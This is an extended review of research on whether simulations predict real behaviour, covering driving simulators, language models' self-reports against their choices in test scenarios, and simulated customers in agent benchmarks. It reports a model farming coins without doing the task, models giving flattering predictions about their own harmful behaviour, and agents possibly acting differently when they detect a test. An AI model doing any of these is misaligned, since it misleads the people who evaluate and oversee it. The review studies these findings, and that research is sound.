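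This experiment supports the assumption better than a presence rating does, because it includes a real-world comparison. A headset seems to bring the body's response to heights closer to the real one. But both formats used the same photorealistic video, so the experiment doesn't show whether a cartoon fire truck would have worked as well. It also measured people's brain and heart responses rather than their choices.

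Arias and colleagues found that people could have similar impressions of a real and a virtual place but behave differently in them. People answered questions about the colours of objects while they were in the Lund lecture hall, a basement corridor or a virtual copy of either. During the questions, an alarm bell rang behind them. Visible reactions were less common in virtual reality, and people there were significantly worse at saying where the sound came from. Some people in the real rooms also ignored the alarm, partly because the researcher beside them did nothing. That makes the experiment a poor guide to real fires, but it shows that a good visual copy of a room doesn't guarantee the same response to an event in it.

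### Five simulators and one autobahn

*The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance* (Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues, 2016), a study at the carmaker Daimler, directly tested whether realism improves validity by comparing five simulators with the same real driving task. About 50 people drove on a German autobahn, and about 50 others drove in each simulator. They all followed a car at 90 km/h, trying to stay 50 metres behind it, while doing tasks such as tuning a radio or entering an address.

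The best-equipped simulator had a full-sized Mercedes inside a moving dome, with a picture all around the car. The researchers counted this as two simulators because they could turn the car inside the dome to reproduce either mainly sideways or mainly forward motion. The other three simulators did not move. The table converts the study's estimates into percentage differences from driving on the road. The estimates allow for differences such as age and simulator sickness.

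| Simulator | Variation in lane position | Variation in gap to car ahead | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, mainly sideways | −10% | +53% | +11% |
| Moving, mainly forward | +10% | +47% | +14% |
| Fixed, full car, 220° view | +30% | +95% | +14% |
| Fixed, full car, 82° view | +44% | +114% | +21% |
| Fixed, seat and dashboard, 83° view | +36% | +83% | +21% |

All five simulators met a strict definition of relative validity, which required the differences between tasks to be the same size as on the road. A few mismatches were statistically significant but small. An engineer who only wanted to know which task distracts drivers most could therefore have used a simulator consisting of a seat in front of three flat screens.

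The moving simulators came much closer to the values measured on the road, at least for steering and the gap to the car ahead. Klüver and colleagues suggest that this was because the tasks took drivers' eyes off the road. A driver looking at the radio can't sense the car drifting in a fixed simulator, but can still feel it in a moving one. The moving simulators also had the widest view, though widening the view in the fixed ones from 82° to 220° made a smaller difference.

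Sitting in a complete car did not make the results more valid. The seat and dashboard gave results slightly closer to those from real roads than the full car with a similar view did on two measures, and did about as well on the third. The comparison is imperfect because the dashboard version used software for an older model of Mercedes, but the result fits with the driving review by Wynne and colleagues, which found no straightforward relationship between fidelity and validity.

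In all five simulators, the gap to the car ahead varied far more than on the road. The researchers suggest that the autobahn drivers stayed closer to the car in front to stop others cutting in. The simulated traffic never cut in, so drivers in the simulators had no such reason to stay close. If this explanation is right, the simulators needed traffic that sometimes cut in, rather than better graphics or more motion.

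Most of the drivers were Daimler employees and their average age was 50, so the percentages may not apply to other people. In the fixed simulators, older drivers, especially older women, controlled the car less well than younger ones, but this difference was small or absent on the road and in the moving simulators. A fixed simulator could therefore mislead researchers about which drivers are most at risk from distraction.

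### Which parts have to be realistic?

The autobahn results make more sense if fidelity has several parts that matter to different degrees. Besides physical and psychological fidelity, a training simulator can have affective fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the emotions of the real task, and ergonomic fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the movements. Face validity, which is how realistic users think a simulator is, also differs from construct validity, which is how well it represents the task. One test of construct validity is whether real-world experts outperform beginners in the simulator.

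Appearance is arguably secondary in training because people learn a skill by practising its movements, decisions and use of attention. Graphics and face validity probably help mainly by making trainees willing to use the simulator. Similarly, a researcher studying how people catch a ball needs a simulated ball that follows the right path and gives the right depth cues, but it doesn't need to look like a ball.

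This argument is plausible but not established. There is more evidence that simulations fail to reproduce movements and attention than that fixing these failures improves results. People make larger and faster strokes in virtual table tennis than in the real game. Expert surgeons shift their gaze more often in a real operation than in a simulated one, perhaps because of the noise, distraction and stress. A more detailed picture of the table or the patient probably wouldn't fix either problem.

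Copying the real world exactly can even make a simulation worse. Klüver and colleagues cite experiments in which people drove better, and found the simulator more realistic, when sideways motion was set to 60 to 70 per cent of its true strength rather than full strength.

Which kinds of fidelity matter also depends on the claim being tested. Affective fidelity was essential for the virtual Milgram experiment, since participants who felt nothing would have had no difficulty continuing. It matters much less for testing whether a radio is harder to operate than a phone.

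### Do realism ratings predict accuracy?

There is very little evidence on whether a participant's realism rating predicts how well the simulation agrees with field data. Schöne, Klüver and their colleagues tested different people in the simulation and in the real setting, so they couldn't check whether the people who found the simulation most realistic also behaved most like they do in the real setting.

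Arias and colleagues unintentionally came close to testing this. They adjusted one virtual copy of the Lund corridor until it looked right to three researchers, who stood in the real corridor and compared the two by raising and lowering the headset. They left another copy at its normal proportions, although the far end looked too distant. Other people then estimated the distance to the end, which was actually 26.2 metres away. Their average estimates were 20.7 metres in the real corridor, 18.1 in the normal copy and 16.7 in the one that looked right.

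Distance estimates differed significantly from those in the real corridor only in the adjusted copy, although the two copies didn't differ significantly from each other. For nearer objects, the average estimates in the adjusted copy were slightly closer to the real ones. Arias and colleagues couldn't explain the result, but the adjustment had enlarged distant objects, which would tend to make them look nearer. Three experts judged the realism, rather than the people who estimated the distances, so the result is only a hint that a simulation can look more realistic and be less accurate.

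The road authority with the painted bars could test this properly by building eight versions of its simulator, combining plain or detailed graphics, a fixed or moving car, and no penalty or a cash penalty for speeding. Each volunteer would drive one version, with and without the bars, and then rate how realistic it was. The authority would also record the volunteers' speeds in their own cars at the real bend, several times before painting the bars and several times after, and at a similar bend without bars to allow for other changes.

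The authority would compare each version's average realism rating with its error, which is the difference between the bars' effect on speed in the simulator and on the road. Suppose people rated a detailed version without penalties 5.5 out of 7 for realism, and a plain version with penalties 3.5. If the bars cut speeds by 12 km/h in the detailed version, 8 km/h in the plain one and 7 km/h on the road, choosing the version with the higher rating would mean choosing the less accurate one.

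Within each version, the authority could also check whether the drivers who gave the highest ratings responded to the bars most like they did on the road. Each driver would have to repeat the simulator drive, because one drive is a noisy measure of a person's response. The result might differ from that of the comparison between versions. For instance, people who play a lot of games might rate every simulator as unrealistic and also drive oddly in all of them. Ratings would then predict how closely each driver's simulator behaviour matched their road behaviour, but not show which simulator to buy.

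The comparison between versions has only eight data points, however many people take part, so a correlation weaker than about 0.7 would not be statistically significant. Testing dozens of versions would be too expensive for one road authority. But researchers already run many studies comparing driving in simulators with driving on real roads, and they could pool their results if they all asked drivers the same question about realism.

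## Do language models act in simulated settings as they say they would?

Researchers can ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, about its behaviour with a questionnaire or an open question. They can then compare its answers with its choices in a written scenario or in a software sandbox, where it acts by typing commands. A model produces text both when it describes its behaviour and when it acts, whereas a driver answers a survey in words but slows down with a pedal. The simulated settings are also much cruder than a driving simulator, since many are only a few sentences long.

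### Four rooms of letters

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) used a very simple environment to test whether models' choices matched their stated preferences. They wanted a way to measure a model's welfare, if it has any, and assumed that a being tends to be better off when more of its preferences are satisfied. The test is also useful to people who doubt that models have welfare.

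The researchers first asked three of Anthropic's Claude models what they would like to talk about, wording the question three ways and asking each version 100 times. Another model extracted keywords from the answers. When asked what they would most like to discuss, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 mainly wrote about consciousness and understanding, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured AI and creativity. The researchers then wrote letters about each model's leading topics, usually four.

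They then built a text environment with four rooms off a hallway and 20 letters in each room, all messages from imaginary users. One room held the letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. The program first took the model through all four rooms and showed it the first 25 words of every letter. The model could then move around, read and answer letters, or wait.

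Each model did ten sessions in each of three conditions, making 90 in all. In the free condition, it could enter any room at no cost. In the costly condition, it paid 20 coins to enter the favourite room, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the rewarded condition, it earned coins by entering rooms, and the criticism room paid ten times as much as the favourite one. The researchers never explained what the coins were for.

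They measured engagement by counting letters rather than time, which would have been hard to interpret because the models spent long periods writing reflections or repeating the same action. The table shows the average share of letters that came from the favourite room. A model with no preference would be expected to take about 25 per cent of its letters from each room.

| Model | Free | Costly | Rewarded |
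|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Opus 4 still favoured its stated interests when doing so meant giving up the most, although it read about twice as many critical letters as in the free condition. Its 33 per cent share in the rewarded condition is weaker evidence, because the share ranged from 7 to 58 per cent over only ten sessions.

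Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference when the rooms were free, but costs almost eliminated it. Sonnet 4 failed to grasp that it could pay once and then stay in a room to read more letters. It may therefore have been responding to a misunderstood price, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that its preference was weak.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no clear favourite room, even when the rooms were free. In four of the ten free sessions, it read two letters in each room. When the researchers introduced rewards, it went in and out of the criticism room to collect coins, which it could do without reading anything, and earned an average of 1,150 in ten minutes.

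Small changes to the program could also change what this model did. In a trial version, Tagliabue and Dung told the model how many of a room's 20 letters it had read, and it then finished every letter in the room before moving on. They discarded this version, in which the shares might have depended more on which room the model entered first than on its interests.

In a separate experiment, they gave these models and a fourth, Hermes 3, a wellbeing questionnaire designed for people, with 42 statements on topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. Scores could range from 42 to 294. They kept the statements the same but added irrelevant material to the instructions. When they asked Opus 4 to put its answers in a code block, its average score rose from 178 to 204. When they asked 3.7 Sonnet to rate an unrelated dialogue before each statement, its average rose from 210 to 253. Repeated runs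 with the same instructions gave similar scores, so a researcher who used only one version would have thought the scores very reliable.

### Two measures from the same model

In the free condition, the stated interests of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 predicted which letters they would read. The experiment could have given a different result, as it did for 3.7 Sonnet. The models named their interests and explored the rooms in separate conversations, so they weren't just staying consistent with an answer they could still see. For these two models, the results are evidence that stated interests are related to choices.

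But both results could come from the same writing habit. A model trained to present itself as thoughtful might write about consciousness when asked about its interests and, when given a choice of letters, open the ones about consciousness. This habit is a preference if a preference is just a stable tendency to choose something, but it is much weaker evidence about welfare, because the two measures may share a bias. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that their method assumes the choices reflect preferences and not, for example, a tendency to produce responses that please people.

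The choice of rooms also made it easier to find agreement between what the model said and what it did. The researchers based one room on the model's own answers and filled the others with coding problems, chores and insults. A model that liked any open-ended conversation would have preferred the first room even if its letters had been about medieval history. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Opus 4 prefers the topics it named to other interesting ones.

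### Larger comparisons find a gap

Studies with more models and a wider range of behaviour have mostly found that self-reports predict behaviour poorly. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) tested 25 models on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. It rewrote statements from psychological questionnaires as statements about the advice a model gives, then used these to create more than 2,000 situational judgement tests, short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the people asked preferred waiting, while Grok 4 recommended booking.

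The researchers compared the models' advice with their self-reports using only scenarios on which people disagreed, since a model might recommend an obviously sensible action whatever its general tendencies. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because how often a model recommends the impulsive action depends partly on how attractive the scenario makes it, so a rate of 50 per cent doesn't correspond to the middle of the rating scale.

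The failure to predict rankings is more serious. Models that rated themselves as more impulsive did not reliably give more impulsive advice. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably go with advice consistent with it. However, Taubenfeld and colleagues required the models to recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences, because otherwise most of them hedged. The results therefore apply when a user insists on a single, short recommendation, and may not describe what a model would normally write.

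The gap may also arise because questionnaires written for people cover the wrong topics for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were stable and grouped into five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated 300 of them for the same traits.

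The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. Noise in the human ratings can't fully explain this, since those ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. People and AI judges agreed fairly well about how guarded each model was (a correlation of 0.63), but the correlation between the models' own descriptions and the human ratings was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded.

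The highest correlation between models' self-reports and people's ratings was 0.40, for verbosity, though with only 25 models the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity was only weakly related to how many words a model wrote. On responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. With AI judges alone, this part of the questionnaire would have seemed to work well.

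People's stated values also predict their choices in scenarios poorly. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about ten values, including security, tradition and benevolence, followed by scenarios based on requests for advice on Reddit. Each scenario offered four actions written to express different values. The correlation between stated values and those expressed in the choices was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Each correlation compares scores on only ten values, so the difference is little evidence that people are more consistent than models.

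The average choices of models and people were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.99 across the ten values. This may be because some actions were better advice than others. In one scenario, a separated parent is upset that their former partner plans to introduce their three-year-old to a new girlfriend. The options include meeting to clarify what they had agreed and reminding the former partner of family traditions. A person who values tradition might still think a meeting more useful. We would then learn what that person considers good advice, but little about their values.

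The size of the gap also depends on which answers a researcher allows. In an experiment in *Mind the Gap* (2026), models could give a neutral answer when asked to compare values in the abstract. This removed weak preferences and substantially raised the correlation between the models' stated preferences and their choices in scenarios where they had to pick an option. But when models could answer "depends" in the scenarios, many did so consistently, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. In Contreras's questionnaire, models' ratings of direct statements had almost no relationship with their answers to multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies, although both were self-reports. Some of the apparent gap between words and actions may therefore be a difference between question formats.

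### When self-reports do predict behaviour

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether self-reports predict behaviour better when the questions are specific and when the model answers them in the same conversation as the task. Eleven models played a card game involving risk and were tested on whether they went along with other people's answers, were honest about their own confidence, and showed implicit stereotypes.

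The researchers varied three things, with two versions of each (a 2×2×2 design). The first was the questionnaire. One version covered the Big Five, which are broad personality traits such as agreeableness, and the other asked about the particular task, for instance whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. The second was whether the model did the task in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a new one. The third was how the researchers created variation between runs, either by changing technical settings and instructions or by asking the model to adopt different personas.

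Each correlation came from roughly 54 to 60 runs of one model, so it shows whether that model's self-report changes with its behaviour from run to run. Contreras examined whether self-reports could rank different models. The table gives average correlations for the specific questions without personas.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
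| Going along with others | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Specific questions predicted behaviour clearly better than Big Five traits did. In the same conversation, answers to specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks, while no Big Five trait exceeded 0.07. Broad traits also predict specific behaviour weakly in people, with correlations rarely above about 0.20.

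Giving the questionnaire and the test in the same conversation brought models' answers and behaviour closer together most on the test of going along with others, probably because the questionnaire influenced the behaviour. It asked the model to evaluate a particular way of acting, and models then tended to act that way. The road authority would have the same problem if it asked volunteers whether they intended to slow down at painted bars and then immediately tested them. The volunteers might slow down because of the question, which drivers on the real road wouldn't have been asked.

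In separate conversations, the questionnaire had little chance of predicting how much a model went along with others, because that behaviour was not stable. Its correlation between the two set-ups was −0.02, even with the same technical settings. Noise weakens correlations, and this is an extreme case. Behaviour on the stereotype test, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.98 between the two set-ups.

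The negative correlations on the stereotype test mean that stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this because studies of people sometimes find the same reversal. Someone who knew about the reversal could still use the self-report, but a developer who took it at face value would choose the wrong version of a model.

The models also differed widely. Only two of the 11 kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations. Claude 4.5 Haiku's correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.65, while Qwen 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Personas generally made self-reports more consistent between conversations, but they didn't restore the correlation with behaviour in any model that had lost it. Giving a chatbot a cautious persona may therefore make it describe itself as cautious without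 making it act more cautiously.

These results explain only part of the conflict between the studies. Tagliabue and Dung found agreement even though they used separate conversations, while Taubenfeld and colleagues found little agreement even though they asked about the same kind of advice that their scenarios tested. A closer match between the question and the task probably helped in Tagliabue and Dung's four-room experiment, since asking a model what it wants to discuss is almost the same as asking which letters it wants to answer. They also needed only to find one favourite among four very different rooms. Ranking 25 models is harder, just as it is harder to rank drivers using a driving simulator than to show that they slow down on average.

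### Knowledge of itself or of AI in general?

A model may predict its own behaviour correctly only because it has learned from its training data how AI assistants usually behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this possibility with nine behavioural evaluations and 12 model entries, some of which were the same model with and without extra reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, in each of several academic subjects. The model had to predict its own rate for every subject, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the measured rates. They did the same for the other evaluations and compared the results with those of predictions that did not rely on self-knowledge.

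| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, given a description | 0.04 |
| Model's answer about AI in general, given a description | 0.16 |
| Model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model's answer about AI in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
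| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models predicted better when they saw the exact questions, which fits Kocielnik and colleagues' finding that specific questions work better. But they did no better when asked about themselves than about AI in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. How other models had behaved was a better guide to where a new model would misbehave than the new model's own answers.

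Models consistently gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general. The rates of harmful behaviour they predicted were 15 percentage points lower for themselves. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject. More advanced models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying what was distinctive about themselves.

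Models mostly did badly in the same academic subjects, so predicting which ones they would get wrong took only a general idea of AI, not knowledge of the particular model. Models differed much more in how they followed company policies during long tasks, but their predictions about themselves were still weak. That test was harder, though, because they saw only the start of each task and had to predict the rest.

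Tagliabue and Dung could use a similar control by adding a fifth room with letters based on another model's interests. Opus 4 could then choose between letters about consciousness, written for it, and letters about AI and creativity, written for 3.7 Sonnet. If it read equal numbers of both, its original answers would have reflected a general liking for such conversations rather than a preference for its own topics.

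Models also have trouble identifying the reasons for a choice they have just made. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), models chose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. They also named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers used each model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. The resulting formula predicted about 80 per cent of choices in new problems, but the attribute the model named had the most influence in the formula only 61 per cent of the time.

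The model's explanations may be somewhat better than this suggests. When the formula predicts the wrong option, the attribute it picks will usually favour that option, so even an accurate explanation will count as a mismatch. If all the matches came from the 80 per cent of cases that the formula predicted correctly, the agreement in those cases would be about 76 per cent. The models' choices were also systematic enough to predict without their explanations, so scenarios can be useful for studying a model's behaviour even when its self-reports are poor.

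### The missing field data

These studies measure behaviour in tests, so they resemble comparing a driver survey with a driving simulator, without camera footage from real roads. If what a model says it would do differs from what it does in a test, we don't know which is closer to its behaviour in deployment. Contreras came closest to normal use by collecting free-form replies to everyday requests, but the 20 requests were written for the study and the replies were not records of conversations with real users.

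Suppose a model predicts that it will abandon a correct answer in 5 per cent of disagreements with users, but does so in 30 per cent of test scenarios. If deployment records show a rate of 28 per cent, the self-report was badly wrong. If they show 6 per cent, the scenarios were misleading, perhaps because the simulated users were more insistent than real ones. Developers can use deployment records to check forecasts of a model's behaviour, and they could use the same records to check its self-reports.

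Field data for the four-room experiment would be harder to find, because users normally choose the topic and a deployed model rarely gets to choose between conversations. Anthropic has, however, let Claude Opus 4 end abusive conversations. Researchers with access to the records could see what kinds of messages led it to leave, then test whether it avoided similar messages in the criticism room.

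## Do simulated users and worlds predict how well AI agents perform in reality?

Deployment records are hard to obtain, but researchers can also assess whether an AI agent can do a job by testing it in a simulation, then replacing the simulated part with the real one and testing it again. The real part might be a person typing messages to a customer-service agent, or the robot that a control program operates. Roboticists call the difference between the two sets of results the sim-to-real gap.

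### How τ-bench tests a customer-service agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests a language model as a customer-service agent, with another language model, the user simulator, playing the customer. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The agent gets a written company policy and software tools for reading and changing a database of invented customers and either orders or flights. It can't see the customer's instructions, so it has to ask what the customer wants.

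One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so she can't do both. The simulator's instructions are to ask how much she would save each way, choose whichever saves more money, and be sad and very brief.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed. Mei's agent passes if it has returned the bottle, changed nothing else, and mentioned the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The researchers rewrote each customer's instructions until the policy allowed only one outcome, which makes the check fast and repeatable. But the check is incomplete because, as Yao and colleagues point out, an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by issuing a refund without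 asking the customer to confirm.

Newer benchmarks still use simulated customers. *T1-Bench* (2026) uses one for tasks that involve searching, booking and cancelling. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor to τ-bench, called τ²-bench, in which a telecoms company's simulated customer can also use tools, as a real customer might when a technician talks them through a repair.

### Replacing the simulated customer with people

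Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

To compare the simulators with people, they built a User-Sim Index that runs from 0 to 100 and averages six parts. Four describe how customers behave: their style of writing, how they give out information, how they ask for and express certainty, and how they react when things go wrong. Each combines several simple counts, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. For a count with the value M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

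100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

which is 100 when the two are equal. For example, 29 per cent of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o scores only 6.7 on that count.

The fifth part compares the simulator's answers to a satisfaction survey with people's answers. The sixth compares the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, measured the gap in success rates at each level, and averaged the gaps. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored highest among the simulators, and GPT-4o. The scores for people come from comparing the three human groups with one another.

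| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Questions and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Overall index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

The gap between 76.0 and 92.7 is large, but more than two-fifths of it comes from writing style. One of the eight counts in the writing-style part is how often the customer uses a dash, which probably has no effect on whether the agent can change a flight. Both simulators come close to the human score on the agent's success rate.

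The index is therefore a poor guide to which simulator best predicts success. Of the 16 simulators in the main comparison, GPT-4o came closest to people on success rates, although its writing style was among the least human. GPT-5.1 reacted to problems most like a person, yet it was the least accurate of the general-purpose models on success rates. Realism and accuracy are still related, since two small models trained to imitate people did badly on nearly everything. But a developer who wants to forecast an agent's success should choose a simulator by the success-rate part of the index, not by the total.

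### Why helpful customers inflate success

The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, and up to 77.8 per cent with the most favourable ones. Zhou and colleagues call the simulated customers an "easy mode" because they give complete information early and stay cooperative when the agent makes mistakes.

In one task, a person playing a customer who wants to return an air purifier was asked for a name, postcode and order number. They replied only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, when the agent opened the wrong reservation, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could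 do.

Such habits plausibly raise the success rate, but the simulators differ from people and from each other in many ways, so the comparison can't show which habits matter. Other faults lower the success rate. The agent did worse with the four models specially trained to imitate people than with real people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following their instructions. A simulator that was both too helpful and too confused could match the success rate with real people by accident.

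Asking the simulator to be more realistic didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the human 11 per cent. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the human 6 per cent, and the average error in success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might work. Separately, an agent may detect from unrealistic messages that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

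### What the automatic check misses

People and the automatic check often disagreed about whether the agent had succeeded. The people playing the customers judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the check misses what users care about. It does, but customers also can't reliably judge some of what the check measures. For example, a customer will probably be satisfied with a refund that the company's policy forbids.

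The check can also reward an agent for doing nothing. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an audit of ten agent benchmarks in which an agent that took no action passed 38 per cent of airline tasks, presumably because refusing the request was often correct. Caban proposes that losses of validity multiply. If the tasks preserve 70 per cent of what a test should measure, the simulation 80 per cent and the scoring 75 per cent, 42 per cent is left. Caban offers this as a rule of thumb, and errors can combine in other ways. In τ-bench, helpful customers raise the agent's score while a strict check lowers it, so the two errors could partly cancel out.

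### Other simulators, other customers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Lost in Simulation*, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first ran all 115 shop tasks with four different models playing the customer. The same agent had a success rate of 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A gap of nearly 9 percentage points between two agents on a leaderboard would look like real progress.

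The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom did four tasks from a set of 18. They had chosen three tasks from each of six levels of difficulty, based on how many times, from zero to five, the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50 per cent by design. With Americans it was 45.2 per cent.

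This error is small because larger errors at different difficulty levels partly cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed all five runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0 per cent of the time with Americans. Chance probably explains some of the first result, because an agent with a 30 per cent chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about 17 per cent of the time. Chance in the simulated runs is a less likely explanation for the second result, although with three tasks at each level, one unusual task could make a large difference.

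The error also depended on who the customer was:

| Participants in the United States | Agent's success rate | Average error across difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

For the first group, the overall rate is almost identical to the simulated 50 per cent, so someone who checked only that rate would have judged the simulator accurate, even though it was wrong by an average of 11.7 points at each level. For the second group, the simulation was less accurate and overestimated success. The difference in success between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew to 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though that age group included only 22 Black people. Success rates for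 young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43 and 47 per cent, with no statistically significant differences between countries.

Both teams found that simulated customers were politer than people and that the agent's score depended on which model played the customer. A τ-bench score is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent will succeed with people. Zhou and colleagues found that most general-purpose simulators were too easy overall, while Seshadri and colleagues found that theirs was too easy on some tasks and too hard on others. Both may be right, because the two teams used different agents and Zhou and colleagues included the airline tasks.

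The people in both studies were paid to act out a script. They had not lost their own luggage, and may have been more patient than someone who had. As with the headset and the sports hall drill, neither side of the comparison is the real situation.

Each team also had people talk to only one agent, so neither study could test whether the simulators would rank agents correctly, which a company choosing between two agents needs to know.

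### Interviewers ranked in simulation

*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did test a ranking by comparing five AI interviewers, which are programs that question people for market or social research. Each interviewed 30 people on each of three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of generative AI at work. That made 15 studies with 450 people in total, who talked about their own lives. Such interviewers normally question recruited volunteers like these, so the studies are much closer to field data than scripted complaints about an air purifier are.

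The researchers reviewed the literature on interviewing to decide what had to be realistic, and chose six traits that affect how an interview goes: knowledge of the topic, understanding of questions, self-reflection, memory, talkativeness and willingness to share private things. Each simulated participant had a low, medium or high level of each trait and a bank of 200 invented memories, only six of them about the topic. When the interviewer asked a question, the program retrieved the five memories that seemed most relevant, with random errors if the participant had a poor memory, and a language model used them to write an answer. The researchers instructed the model to hesitate, leave answers incomplete and avoid hopeful endings.

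The researchers scored every interviewer on 12 measures, including how much relevant material it obtained, how many of the planned subjects it covered and how many leading questions it asked. Across the 15 combinations of interviewer and topic, scores from interviews with simulated participants had an average correlation of 0.86 with scores from interviews with humans. Rank correlations were similar, so the order was mostly the same. One interviewer, LLMRoleplay, covered the most planned subjects and obtained the most relevant material in both settings. Another annoyed both kinds of participant by repeatedly asking the same question.

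Some of this agreement didn't depend on the simulated participants being realistic, because an interviewer that tends to ask leading questions will probably ask them of anybody. The researchers also set the mix of traits using questionnaires from the people in the same studies, help that a researcher starting on a new topic wouldn't have. But the results didn't depend on a powerful simulator. Models with only 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, achieved an average correlation of 0.83.

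Agreement was weakest for how comfortable participants felt (0.60) and how they rated the experience (0.67). When a question made people uncomfortable, they often kept quiet during the interview and complained in the survey afterwards. The simulated participants tended to tell the interviewer directly, so it changed the subject. Yet three experts in qualitative research had rated excerpts from the simulated interviews as no less realistic than excerpts from the human ones, so a transcript can look convincing even if a real person would have said nothing about their discomfort.

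### A robot that slid along walls

By then, robotics researchers had been testing for several years whether simulations rank systems correctly. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory room containing cardboard obstacles and built a virtual copy. They ran nine navigation programs both in the copy and on a small wheeled robot in the room. The robot took about 40 hours to do its share of the 810 runs, while the simulated runs took under a minute.

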